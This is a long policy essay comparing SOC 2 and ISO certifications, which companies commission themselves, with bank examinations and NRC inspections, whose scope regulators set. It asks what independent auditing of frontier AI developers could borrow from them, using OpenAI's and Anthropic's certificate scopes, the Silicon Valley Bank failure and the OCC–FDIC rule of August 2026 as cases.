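# Examinations scoped by an outside supervisor compared with audits commissioned by management, and what frontier AI oversight could take from them

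## What does a company decide when it commissions its own security certificate?

In assurance, an independent reviewer checks a claim or a state of affairs against stated criteria and reports the result to people who cannot check it themselves. The yearly audit of a company's accounts is a familiar example. Security assurance works the same way. A company that holds other people's data hires an outside reviewer, usually an accounting firm or a certification body, to check its access rights, logs, backups and staff procedures. The company then shows the report to customers, insurers or government offices, who rely on it without having seen what the reviewer saw.

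Companies buy security assurance in two main forms, attestations and certifications. In an attestation, an independent practitioner reports on claims that a company's management makes about its own systems. The most common one in the software industry is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), a format that belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a certification, an accredited body certifies that a company's management system meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, which can be unfavourable. It is not a certification, as the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki explains in a Journal of Accountancy podcast, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

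The value of a security review depends on its scope, meaning the systems, people, period, criteria and samples it covers. The company pays for the review and decides most of its scope. This works tolerably well against hackers and careless staff, since management wants to guard against them as much as customers do. It is much less clear that it works when the danger is the company's own leaders. Executives at a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) could misuse those models and order engineers to bypass the controls that bind everyone else, and these executives also commission the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of these companies, observes that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use non-public information.

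In some older industries, an outside body makes that choice instead of the company. Bank examiners, who work for public supervisors such as the Federal Reserve, decide which of a bank's systems to review and can demand that the bank correct the problems they find. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors on site at each nuclear power plant and tests the plant's guards with mock armed attacks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and chooses which of their audits to review. In examinations and inspections like these, a public authority or a body set up by law chooses what to look at. How much such powers add depends on how much a company decides for itself when it has no examiner, and a SOC 2 engagement shows that fairly exactly.

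### A SOC 2 engagement, choice by choice

The accountants' rules have names for the parties. Management is the "responsible party", the one answerable for the thing under review, and a "specified party" is an intended user of a report with a restricted readership, in the definitions that CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, sets out. The rules also provide for three grades of work: agreed-upon procedures, reviews and examinations. SOC 2 belongs to the last and most demanding grade. The accountant must obtain "reasonable assurance", the same level as in an audit of financial statements, according to AICPA staff in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*. (The word "examination" is unlucky here. A bank examiner arrives by legal right, an accountant by contract, and "attestation" is the safer name for what the accountant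 does.)

Management first picks the auditor. It can get prices and timetables from several licensed firms and hire whichever it likes. Many companies now start with a software platform that gathers evidence automatically and then refers them to an audit firm. Plante Moran, an accounting firm with an interest in the matter, advises companies in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) to choose the auditor before the platform, to check the auditor's independence, licence and peer-review record, and to distrust "guaranteed" results. Accountants quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warn that an audit firm puts its independence in question if it accepts unrealistic deadlines or takes referrals from a platform that promises clients a favourable outcome. A company that wants a lenient audit can therefore find one, though how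 many do so is a separate question. Researchers have run a field experiment on how audit results change when the audited firm no longer picks and pays the auditor.

Management next decides which system the SOC 2 report will cover, and that system need not be the whole company. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* explains that an auditor can apply the criteria to a subsidiary, division or operating unit, to a single function, or to one type of information. According to Sikich's *How TSC trust services criteria can improve your business*, management starts by identifying the relevant servers and the system's boundaries. A company with one paid service and a large research infrastructure can therefore commission a report on the paid service alone. The auditor has no grounds to object as long as the report accurately states the boundary.

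Management then selects the criteria. The AICPA groups them into five "trust services categories":

- security: protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage
- availability: whether the system is up and usable as promised
- processing integrity: whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation
- confidentiality: protection of sensitive information of any sort
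- privacy: the handling of personal information in particular

Only the security category is compulsory. Sikich suggests that a company choose the others by checking its contracts and service agreements for what it has promised customers. That is sensible for ordinary buyers of cloud software. It is a rather poor fit for an AI model that its developer keeps in-house, because nobody outside has bought the model and the developer has made no promises to customers about it.

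The fourth task is to supply a written description of the system and a signed assertion about it. The US Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans* (2022) sets out the components of a Type 2 report. In it, management asserts, among other things, that the description fairly presents the system as designed and implemented throughout the period, that the controls were suitably designed and, for some engagements, that they operated effectively. In the outline the Journal of Accountancy gives, the accountant's opinion then covers the same points, followed by the tests and their results. The auditor is therefore answering a question that management framed, sometimes with the auditor's help. Linford & Co, an audit firm, reports that the auditor often drafts the description for the company, which reviews the draft for accuracy and remains responsible for it. This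 is convenient for a small company with nobody who can write a description, but it means the auditor is judging a text the auditor drafted.

The assertion is a professional convention that an auditor could do without. Under the older rules in AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), which PCAOB's *AT Section 101* repeats almost word for word, a practitioner who had not obtained a written assertion could still report, though in a different form and to a restricted readership. AICPA's *Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 21* (2020) created the "direct examination", in which the accountant measures the subject against the criteria without management first measuring it or making an assertion. SOC 2 did not move to that model. Even under a direct examination, somebody would still have to hire the accountant and agree on what to measure.

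The fifth choice is whether the report covers a single date or a period. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks whether the controls exist and are suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, as KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?* explains, and the auditor also checks whether the controls worked. For example, if a company requires two people to approve any new access to customer data, the Type 1 auditor confirms that the rule exists and that someone has configured the software to enforce it. The Type 2 auditor also samples the access grants made over a period such as six months and looks for the second approval on each. Only the Type 2 test has much chance of catching an executive who told an administrator to skip the rule, and only if the skipped approval falls within the period, the audit's boundary and the sample.

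Most companies also rent computers or services from others, and management decides how the audit treats these subcontractors. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests the subcontractor's relevant controls along with the company's own. Under the "carve-out" method, the report leaves those controls out, though the company can't hide the dependence entirely. According to Unified Compliance's paraphrase, an older edition of the AICPA's guide requires a description that covers privacy to state which stages of the personal information life cycle the subcontractor handles, and tells the auditor to consider how the company uses subcontractors. But a reader who wants to know whether the data centre itself is secure has to get the data centre's report. If an AI developer rents its computing, the controls over the physical machines that hold its model may well be carved out of the developer's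 report.

Last, management largely controls who reads the result. The US Department of Labor document lists the intended readers of a SOC 2 report as the company's management, customers, business partners and other specified parties. The accountants sell a separate cybersecurity report for general users. A company puts its SOC 2 report behind a login or a confidentiality agreement, and it need not circulate a report it dislikes unless a contract requires it to.

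### What an ISO certificate adds, and what it leaves to the company

For ISO/IEC 27001, the certifier instead assesses an information security management system (ISMS), the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews by which an organisation runs its security. The organisation first writes a scope statement naming the services, sites and units that belong to the ISMS. It then assesses its risks and chooses controls to treat them. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 reference controls in four groups (organisational, people, physical and technological), according to *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a guide for corporate buyers by the consultancy Claude Implementation. In its Statement of Applicability, the organisation marks which of these controls it applies and gives a reason for each one it excludes.

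The company can narrow the review in two ways, by leaving a whole department out of the scope statement or by leaving a control out of the Statement of Applicability. The certifier examines excluded controls more closely than it examines the choice of scope. A company that excluded access control for the systems in scope would have to defend the exclusion against its own risk assessment, and a competent auditor would refuse it. The company does not have to defend leaving a research laboratory out of the scope statement in the same way. For this reason, Claude Implementation tells buyers to read the scope statement against the services they actually use, to ask for the Statement of Applicability, and to check the certificate's expiry date and the status of the surveillance audits, which are shorter visits that the certifier makes between full audits.

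The certificate itself is brief. For example, the public *Certificate of Registration* that Schellman, an American certification body, issued to the telecoms company Lumen identifies the organisation, the standards and the "scope of registration". Schellman commits to monitoring Lumen during the certificate's term and states that the certificate does not authorise product labelling. The certificate also cites ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rules that bind certifiers. A reader learns what the certifier looked at and that the certifier was satisfied, but does not see the tests and exceptions that a SOC 2 report would include.

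An accreditation body, commonly the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, assesses the certifier's competence and impartiality. The accreditor is the furthest in the chain from the client's money, but it does not choose what the certifier examines at a given client. That choice starts with an application from the companies that Schellman's *ISO business policy* calls "prospective clients". The firm takes them through the stages of the audit and informs them of their rights and obligations.

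ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same structure to artificial intelligence. Certification is for an AI management system, which covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its effects and keeps improving its procedures. A companion standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify against it. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* describes the purpose of these requirements as ensuring that certificates from different certifiers mean the same thing. The company still writes the scope. For example, ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, states in a footnote to its announcement that its certificate's scope is "limited to" the management system supporting its product ServiceNow AI.

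### What the leading developers' certificates cover

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, for example, the company runs an information security management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 27001:2022 "for OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". (The API is the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models.) This description lists three things OpenAI sells but does not mention the clusters on which it trains its models, the research code, the stored model files or the models that staff use internally before release.

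The list has grown since. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated 28 July, shows which of eight enterprise products have SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. Six have all three, including the API, the coding assistant Codex and a version of ChatGPT for hospitals. ChatGPT Business and a new platform for voice and chat agents have two of the three. A separate block lists federal and Texas approvals for two government versions. The matrix leaves out consumer ChatGPT and, again, research, training and internal use.

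The auditors may still have seen the systems in which OpenAI builds its models or uses them itself. A matrix of products would not list a training cluster in any case, and OpenAI's full SOC 2 report may describe systems that serve both sides of the company, such as the software that manages staff logins. If an auditor tested how OpenAI removes access from employees who leave, the result may apply to research models as well as customers' files. But every scope that OpenAI states in public is a set of commercial or government products, so a reader has no published basis for extending the assurance to its internal systems. OpenAI can be exact about scope when it wants to be. On the portal, it claims compliance with the payment-card standard only for the components of ChatGPT "that support delegated payment processing".

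OpenAI's SOC 2 choices are visible too. It chose Type 2, the stronger form. One report covers January to June 2025 and the next covers July 2025 to June 2026, so the record runs for eighteen months without a gap. The announcements list every category except processing integrity: security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The portal refers to "an independent third-party auditor" without naming the firm, and only authenticated users can open the latest report. None of these choices is unusual or improper, and they suit a company answering questions about data from customers such as Morgan Stanley and Zendesk, both displayed on the portal.

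The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to determine. Anthropic (2025) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January of that year, issued by Schellman under ANAB accreditation, and called it independent validation of "a comprehensive framework" for handling the risks of its AI systems. Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of such certificates, gives the scope. It may be broad, since Anthropic mentions policies for designing and developing AI systems as well as deploying them, which would extend the certificate to earlier stages of work than OpenAI's list of products. Other sources suggest a focus on commercial services. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 and ISO credentials in a help article about commercial products, with copies on request, and a Texas government listing in Carahsoft's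 *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* places the API inside a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", production being where a company serves its customers. In an account of its safety practices, Anthropic again cites the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as independent validation of its risk frameworks. That may be accurate, but an outsider without the scope statement cannot tell how much of the company the validation covers.

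This boundary is in the wrong place for the risks that concern Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including information security, the internal deployment of AI systems and how the company makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. They call the mistake of judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error". A reader who takes a certificate for ChatGPT Enterprise as evidence about OpenAI's training clusters makes this error, and the fault would be more the reader's than OpenAI's.

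### What management may not decide

Within the boundary, the auditor selects the samples and designs the tests, so the company that commissions a review does not dictate its result. Before accepting the work, the auditor must confirm several preconditions, which take up a good part of the AICPA's SOC 2 guide, judging by the table of contents that the bookseller World of Books reproduces. The auditor must be independent of the company and have competent staff. The subject must be appropriate for such a report, and management must be likely to have a reasonable basis for its assertions. The auditor also assesses whether the service commitments in the description are appropriate, which somewhat limits a company's ability to promise little in order to pass easily. The guide also covers requests to change the terms during the engagement.

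If the tests find problems, the auditor can issue a qualified opinion, which accepts the claims apart from a stated problem, or an adverse one, which rejects them. An auditor who cannot get the evidence can decline to give an opinion or resign. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's drafts of early 2026 for the lighter "review" engagement say the practitioner should withdraw if the missing evidence could conceal errors that are both material and pervasive, and may stay and disclaim a conclusion only if withdrawal is impracticable. So management can exclude a system before the work begins, but if it includes the system and then refuses the auditor access, it cannot expect a clean opinion.

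Accounting firms also undergo peer review by other accountants, and state boards license them and take complaints. This oversight is under some strain. Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, concedes in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely too heavily on the software platforms and apply too little judgement of their own. The AICPA also worries about tests that are not tailored to the particular client. It planned to widen its oversight of SOC 2 peer reviews from 1 June 2026, according to CertPro, a compliance vendor. Peer review concerns whether a firm properly tested what it agreed to test, and largely excludes the client's choice of scope.

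Customers still have good reason to want these reports. A bank with several hundred software suppliers cannot send a team to inspect each one, and a supplier could not host teams from several hundred customers. A Type 2 report lets every customer read the same tests and exceptions, at the start of a contract and at each renewal. Plante Moran tells readers to ask further questions if the scope is unclear or the testing is thin. Large customers can also refuse to buy a product until the supplier brings it into scope. The list of services covered by OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has at least doubled from the original three, and customer pressure is a plausible reason, though OpenAI does not give one. This pressure works because customers and suppliers both worry about the customer's data, but no customer has a comparable stake in how the developer's executives use an unreleased model.

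The method is weakest at checking management's own conduct. An auditor of financial statements has an express duty to test for management override, the use of authority by senior managers to bypass controls that everyone else must follow. The attestation rules have required less. The AICPA's 2026 drafts, on which comments closed in June, would require more robust work on fraud and suspected fraud when the auditor assesses risk, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An auditor who finds known or suspected fraud should report it to the responsible party, according to CPA Academy, which trains accountants. That is appropriate if a clerk is stealing, but if the chief executive has told engineers to switch off a control, the warning goes to the company that the chief executive runs, and its effect depends on whether it reaches a director willing to act. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into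 four levels of assurance and expect an auditor to be able to rule out material deception by the audited company only at the fourth. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice in AI at the first.

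## How do bank examiners decide what to inspect in a bank's computer systems?

A bank cannot choose its examiners or keep a computer system from them by leaving it out of a scope statement. Three federal supervisors share the work in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other insured state-chartered banks. The law requires each to carry out a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank it supervises at least once every 12 months, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The supervisor can extend the interval to 18 months, generally for banks with less than $3 billion in assets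 that meet conditions such as good ratings.

An examiner of a national bank may look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. These "visitorial powers" are also the legal basis for matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are formal demands that a bank correct a stated weakness. The OCC and FDIC note in the Federal Register (2026) that supervisors issued MRAs or similar demands long before Congress gave them full enforcement powers. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, recounts in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that for much of its history the OCC could punish a bank only by closing it, which was usually too drastic. Examiners of that period used inspections, questions and threats to get banks to comply, and Congress added milder penalties later.

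Banks rent much of their computing from other companies. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a supervisor may examine the work these companies do for a bank as if the bank did it on its own premises. A company that commissions a SOC 2 report can exclude its data centre from the report, but a bank cannot exclude its data centre from a supervisor's examination. Examiners give technology vendors the same kind of rating as banks, according to *Rating Systems*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's examination guidance. They also assess whether a vendor is financially sound enough to keep serving its client banks.

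### One examination, from the plan to the last follow-up

Suppose that a national bank with $8 billion in assets has just moved its payments software to an outside provider. It also keeps some older servers on an operating system whose maker no longer issues security fixes. (The bank is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.)

The OCC's examiners start with a risk assessment. They read the last examination report, the list of open concerns and the bank's internal audit reports, and they ask what has changed since the last visit. The examiner in charge then writes a scope memorandum, which lists the systems the team will cover, how deeply it will examine each and what it will leave out. No team can test everything, so examiners can choose the wrong systems. They make the final decision, though, and can include old servers even if management argues that they are unimportant.

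The examiners next send a letter requesting items such as network diagrams, records of security fixes, lists of staff with administrator rights, vendor contracts, audit reports and board minutes. At this stage they rely largely on the bank's own documents, much as a SOC 2 auditor relies on a company's description of itself. Then they interview the staff who run the systems, and they test samples. For the old servers, they might compare the bank's records with the settings on a few machines and ask who approved the delay in replacing them. If an administrator answers that a senior executive waived the rule, the answer goes to a public authority rather than, as in a SOC 2 audit, to a firm that the executive's company hired.

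The team next decides which weaknesses deserve a formal finding. At the OCC, examiners, their managers, lawyers and specialists debate the drafts in vetting sessions. According to GAO, examiners at large banks must also document why a proposed matter requiring attention (MRA) was left out of the final letter. This creates a record if a manager drops an awkward finding.

An OCC finding has five parts: the concern, its cause, the consequences of not fixing it, the corrective action required, and a request that the bank commit to a date. For the invented bank, the concern would be the unsupported servers, and the cause might be that nobody is responsible for the budget to replace them. The consequence would be that criminals who lock up a bank's data for ransom could break in more easily. GAO checked 101 OCC findings at 19 institutions and found all five parts in every one.

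OCC policy gives examiners 90 or 120 days from the start of the examination to issue the report, depending on the bank's condition. An MRA goes to the board of directors as well as to management, so a chief executive cannot easily hide it from the board. The bank has 30 days to respond with an action plan. Examiners then check progress every quarter until they confirm that the bank has corrected the problem and that the correction will last.

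GAO analysed all 6,775 concerns that the OCC issued between January 2018 and May 2023 and estimated that 72 percent closed within two years. About 12 percent stayed open for more than four years, mainly in commercial credit, governance and information technology. Examiners told GAO that technology problems can take longer to fix because they are complex and need more resources. IT was also among the three most common subjects of the OCC's concerns in those years.

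Supervisors assign a dedicated team to each large bank, sometimes with desks inside the bank. During the year, the team carries out a series of "target examinations", each on a narrower subject, and sends the bank a letter after each one. It then issues an overall report at the end of the cycle. Supervisors also run horizontal reviews, in which they examine the same subject at several banks at once. An auditor working for a single client can't easily do this. A horizontal review can show that one bank controls its administrator accounts much more loosely than its rivals do, even if the bank is keeping to its own standards.

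### Ratings for the systems and for the people in charge

Examiners express their overall judgement in the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology, which federal and state supervisors share. It has four components:

- audit: whether the bank's internal and external auditors can find serious IT risks and report them to the board
- management: how well the board and senior managers direct and control IT
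- development and acquisition: how the bank builds, buys and changes its systems
- support and delivery: how it runs and protects them from day to day

Examiners rate each of the four components, and the bank's IT as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They use judgement to set the overall rating rather than averaging the component ratings. Inadequate auditing alone normally results in an overall rating of 3 or worse, because nobody can readily verify that the systems are sound. The Federal Reserve considers formal enforcement action warranted in most cases where a bank's overall rating is 4.

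The guidance also states that "the rating system does not drive the scope of an examination". Examiners plan around the risks they see at a particular bank and use the rating system afterwards to organize their findings. If the rating system set the scope, banks could prepare for the items it covers, and examiners might miss a risk that its designers had not thought of. Ratings can still influence later examinations, since a poor one brings closer supervision.

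The audit rating also determines how far examiners may rely on other people's work. They may place "substantial reliance" on a bank's audit results if they rate its auditing 1. At 2, they may still rely on the results but may need to do more of their own checks in some areas. At 3 they must be cautious, and at 4 or 5 they cannot rely on the results at all. A bank's own audits can therefore save an examiner time, but only after the examiner has judged the auditors' independence, competence and coverage. Examiners would treat a vendor's SOC 2 report similarly, as one piece of evidence about how well the bank monitors its suppliers. If the report leaves out the service the bank uses, an examiner can ask what else the bank did to check.

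The management component comes closest to judging the bank's leaders. The Federal Reserve expects directors to say how much risk is acceptable and to make sure that suitable policies and procedures exist, but not to be involved in daily operations. Examiners consider twelve factors, including the quality of the board's oversight, how quickly management corrects known problems, its succession planning, and whether the bank follows its own policies and controls. The description of a 3 rating allows for managers who "may be unwilling or incapable of addressing deficiencies", a judgment that a SOC 2 auditor has no comparable place to record.

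Most of these factors, though, concern diligence and skill, so a capable but dishonest executive might score well on planning, reporting and succession. None of the twelve directly covers whether a senior manager has ordered staff to bypass a control. An examiner could record such an order as a failure to follow the bank's own policies, and would surely take it seriously, but only after coming across it.

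Supervisors who find misconduct can act against the person responsible. Tarullo recounts that in 1966 Congress gave them power to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and to remove officials who had broken the law or engaged in unsafe practices with certain harmful effects. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added fines. To remove an officer today, a supervisor must show three things. The officer must have committed misconduct, such as breaking a law, breaching a fiduciary duty or engaging in an unsafe practice. The misconduct must have damaged the bank or made damage probable, threatened depositors, or benefited the officer. And the officer must have been dishonest or have shown wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The officer can contest the case at a hearing, but if the officer loses, the supervisor can bar him or her from the whole industry.

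An accountant who writes a SOC 2 report has no power to remove a bank executive, as regulators do. But Congress wrote the removal power to protect banks and their depositors, so it would be harder to use against an executive who used the bank's systems to hurt outsiders without personal gain or damage to the bank. Misuse on any significant scale would probably damage the bank too, though.

### Silicon Valley Bank: findings without escalation

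Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023 for financial reasons mostly unrelated to its computer systems, but it is an unusually well-documented case of examiners who found problems and did not get them fixed. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years by taking deposits, largely from start-ups and technology companies. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. When it announced a loss on the bonds, depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a day. GAO estimates that the failures of SVB and Signature Bank that month cost the federal deposit insurance fund $3.2 billion.

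Supervisors at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC identified many concerns at the two banks from as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions. In July 2022, the Federal Reserve began work on an informal action against SVB, a mild step in which a bank typically commits to corrections. It had still not finished the action when SVB failed eight months later.

GAO then compared how the three supervisors escalate their findings. It read documents on 60 institutions, 20 for each supervisor, and interviewed 109 examiners. Nearly all the Federal Reserve and FDIC findings it read contained most or all of the required parts, but problems arose after examiners wrote them. At one large bank in the sample, the Federal Reserve missed its own time limits on 71 of 160 communications, by a median of 28 days. In another case, about ten months passed between a bank's downgrade and an informal enforcement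 action. At the FDIC, examiners of two institutions said managers had changed or deleted findings without consulting them.

The OCC did best in GAO's review, and one of the cases shows how escalation is supposed to work. Examiners criticised a community bank for weak management of its growing risks. About three months later they started a target examination of its financial technology business, found two violations and took informal action with a warning. The bank kept expanding the business, and the OCC took formal action after the next annual examination. However, GAO did not choose its sample to represent all banks, and it mostly tested whether supervisors had followed their own procedures, not whether the OCC's banks were safer as a result.

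GAO thinks part of the trouble at SVB may have been legal. The Federal Reserve had published guidance on governance and risk management but no specific enforceable standards, and since 2021 its own regulations have ruled out enforcement actions based on a breach of guidance. Federal Reserve officials disagreed, telling GAO that MRAs had been enough to deal with weak governance and that the general law on unsafe practices already let them go further. They may be right about the law, but if they already had that power, the delay is harder to excuse.

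Tarullo puts more weight on judgement. He concludes from the official reviews and the documents the Federal Reserve released that supervisors looked almost exclusively at SVB's process for managing its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and hardly at the liquidity itself, which was steadily worsening. When the bank's models gave unwelcome results, it changed their assumptions, and supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. An examiner of computer systems can make the same mistake by checking that a bank has a policy on security fixes and a committee to review it, but not how many machines are exposed.

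Tarullo acknowledges the limits of this evidence. Studying failed banks does not reveal the failures that supervisors prevented, hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish, and the official reviews are selective. He also notes that statistical studies, taken together, find that supervision makes banks safer. He worries that lapses like this one will recur even under agency leaders who want strict supervision. Senior officials cannot easily see what their examiners are doing, and the procedures they write to control examiners can discourage the judgement that makes examiners useful.

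### What the rule of August 2026 does to IT findings

The OCC and FDIC have since changed what their examiners may demand. Their joint rule, dated 27 August 2026 and effective from 2 November, applies to the 986 institutions under the OCC and the 2,700 under the FDIC. The Federal Reserve is not a party to it. The OCC had used MRAs for concerns of every size, including minor ones. Under the rule an examiner may issue one only in two situations:

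- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and the departure has materially harmed its financial condition. It is also enough if, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, continuing could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.
- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation.

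The agencies define harm to financial condition as financial losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are five of the six components of CAMELS, the general rating supervisors give a bank. The sixth is management. Bad management can still support an MRA on this ground, but only if the examiner can link it to damage to one of the other five components or to the insurance fund.

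Findings about IT and cyber security have to pass the same test. The agencies accept in the Federal Register that a significant risk of disruption through a bank's IT systems may, "in some cases", be likely to cause material financial harm. Whether a weakness qualifies depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, and on whether other controls compensate for the weakness. As an example that points towards a finding, the agencies cite unsupported operating systems and poor management of security fixes. Attackers commonly exploit these weaknesses to interrupt banks or steal their data, and controls elsewhere may not readily offset them. The agencies discuss this under the stricter test for an "unsafe or unsound practice", which requires that harm be likely, so the case for an MRA should be easier to make.

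The hypothetical bank would therefore probably still receive an MRA for its old servers, particularly if they process payments. The examiners might also find an out-of-date list of people with administrator rights and a security policy that nobody had reviewed for three years. Weaknesses like these can let an insider do damage unnoticed. But it is difficult to show that they could reasonably be expected to cost the bank a material sum, so many such findings would probably not meet the threshold for an MRA.

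The other ground for an MRA is a violation of a law or regulation, but failing to follow the agencies' guidelines on safety and soundness does not count as a violation for this purpose. The agencies name those guidelines only as an example, so the exclusion also seems to cover their separate guidelines on information security and the OCC's heightened governance standards for large banks, which take the legal form of guidelines. OCC examiners had told GAO that those standards helped them escalate governance problems, and GAO wanted the Federal Reserve to adopt something similar.

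The agencies also intend to issue MRAs only for "substantive" violations. These include violations that are repeated or widespread, that do more than minimal harm to the bank, its records or its customers, or that involve misconduct by insiders, such as knowingly committing a violation. A bank can therefore receive an MRA if an executive deliberately breaks a banking law, even if the bank loses no money. Breaking only the bank's internal security rules does not lead to an MRA unless the financial test is met some other way.

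A weakness that falls short of an MRA becomes a "supervisory observation". The bank need not act on it or submit a plan, and management need not show it to the board, though the examiner may mention it to the directors informally. Examiners are not allowed to track whether the bank does anything about it, or to turn it into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it for several consecutive examinations. They can still consider the underlying facts when rating the bank. With the out-of-date list of administrators, this puts the examiner close to the position of a SOC 2 auditor, who can point out a problem and leave management to decide whether to fix it.

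The rule is more lenient toward banks than toward their officers and directors, who are still held to the older standards. The agencies had first proposed applying the new definition of an unsafe practice to individuals too, but dropped the idea. They reasoned that one person's misconduct rarely does material harm to a large bank, so an offender there could have escaped any penalty and done the same at a smaller one. The power to remove individuals is also unchanged. However, supervisors will have to find the misconduct first, and a binding demand that a bank clean up its administrator rights was one way to find it.

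### The complaint about paperwork and secrecy

Bankers had pressed for such a change. Commenters told the agencies that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Another commenter objected that MRAs had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private supervision. Both points have some merit. A regulation goes through public comment and a bank can challenge it in court, whereas an examiner's view of good practice reaches a single bank in a confidential letter. The OCC expects the rule to save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year by reducing the number of MRAs.

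Critics replied that weak policies and procedures are often the first sign of trouble, and that a supervisor who waits until material harm is likely may act too late. They also feared that banks would weaken their controls to improve earnings. The agencies answered in the Federal Register that the critics had not shown a link between poor procedures and later losses, and that the agencies' own experience suggested otherwise, but they offered no data. The OCC concedes that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but it considers this unlikely.

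Both sides can use SVB's failure to support their case. The agencies say their new standard would have allowed an MRA in 2022, when a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable, and Tarullo's account of supervisors preoccupied with process partly supports them. But SVB's supervisors could have issued that MRA under the old standard too. They were also slow to act on the problems they had found, and nothing in the rule would make examiners act faster. Tarullo agrees with the bankers that supervisors should not dictate how a bank designs its governance or raise legal requirements by stealth. He still thinks someone needs to look inside a bank, because SVB's reported capital was well above the legal minimum while its bonds were losing value.

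The complaint about secrecy is harder to settle. Examination reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own, even if they are good. Supervisors argue that banks speak more freely in private and that a leaked bad rating could start a run. But a customer who wants to know whether a bank's systems are secure learns nothing from the examination and has to ask for something like a SOC 2 report. Outsiders usually learn how examiners handled a bank only after it fails and an inspector general reports on the losses. After SVB collapsed, the Federal Reserve took the unusual step of publishing many of the supervisory letters it had sent the bank. The FDIC did not do the same for Signature Bank or First Republic, the other large banks that failed that spring.

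## How do nuclear inspectors get into a power plant, and what do they test?

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and sends specialists from its regional offices to join them for particular inspections. It publishes its safety inspection reports and withholds mainly the details of security weaknesses. People who live near a plant can therefore read most of what its inspectors find, whereas a bank's customers never see its examination report.

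### The access rule

The NRC regulation 10 CFR 50.70 gives these inspectors their right of entry. The company that holds a plant's licence (the licensee) must let them inspect its records, premises and activities connected with the licence, according to the text that FindLaw reproduces. On request, it must also give them a rent-free office on the site where nobody can watch or overhear the inspectors. The suggested size is 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. The privacy is useful because a maintenance worker is more likely to mention a skipped test if the shift manager is not listening.

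Inspectors assigned to a plant have a right to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". They don't need an appointment, but they must identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. At a power reactor, the licensee must ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell anyone else at the plant that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. This ban matters most for problems that staff could fix in minutes, such as a fire door wedged open.

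The NRC began placing resident inspectors at plants in mid-1978, and the companies resisted some of the terms, according to Davis's report to the commissioners, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (1979). Of 26 comments on the draft rule, sixteen complained about the size of the inspectors' office and eight about access. Baltimore Gas & Electric thought the inspectors would duplicate its own quality assurance department's work. Others wanted to keep proprietary information from inspectors or look into the inspectors' personal histories, and the NRC refused both requests.

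One commenter objected that the rule amounted to a search without a warrant, which the Supreme Court had recently forbidden in a case about workplace inspections. The NRC replied that licensees consent to inspection in advance and that the Court had made an exception for heavily regulated businesses. The consent argument would not apply to a company that needs no licence to operate.

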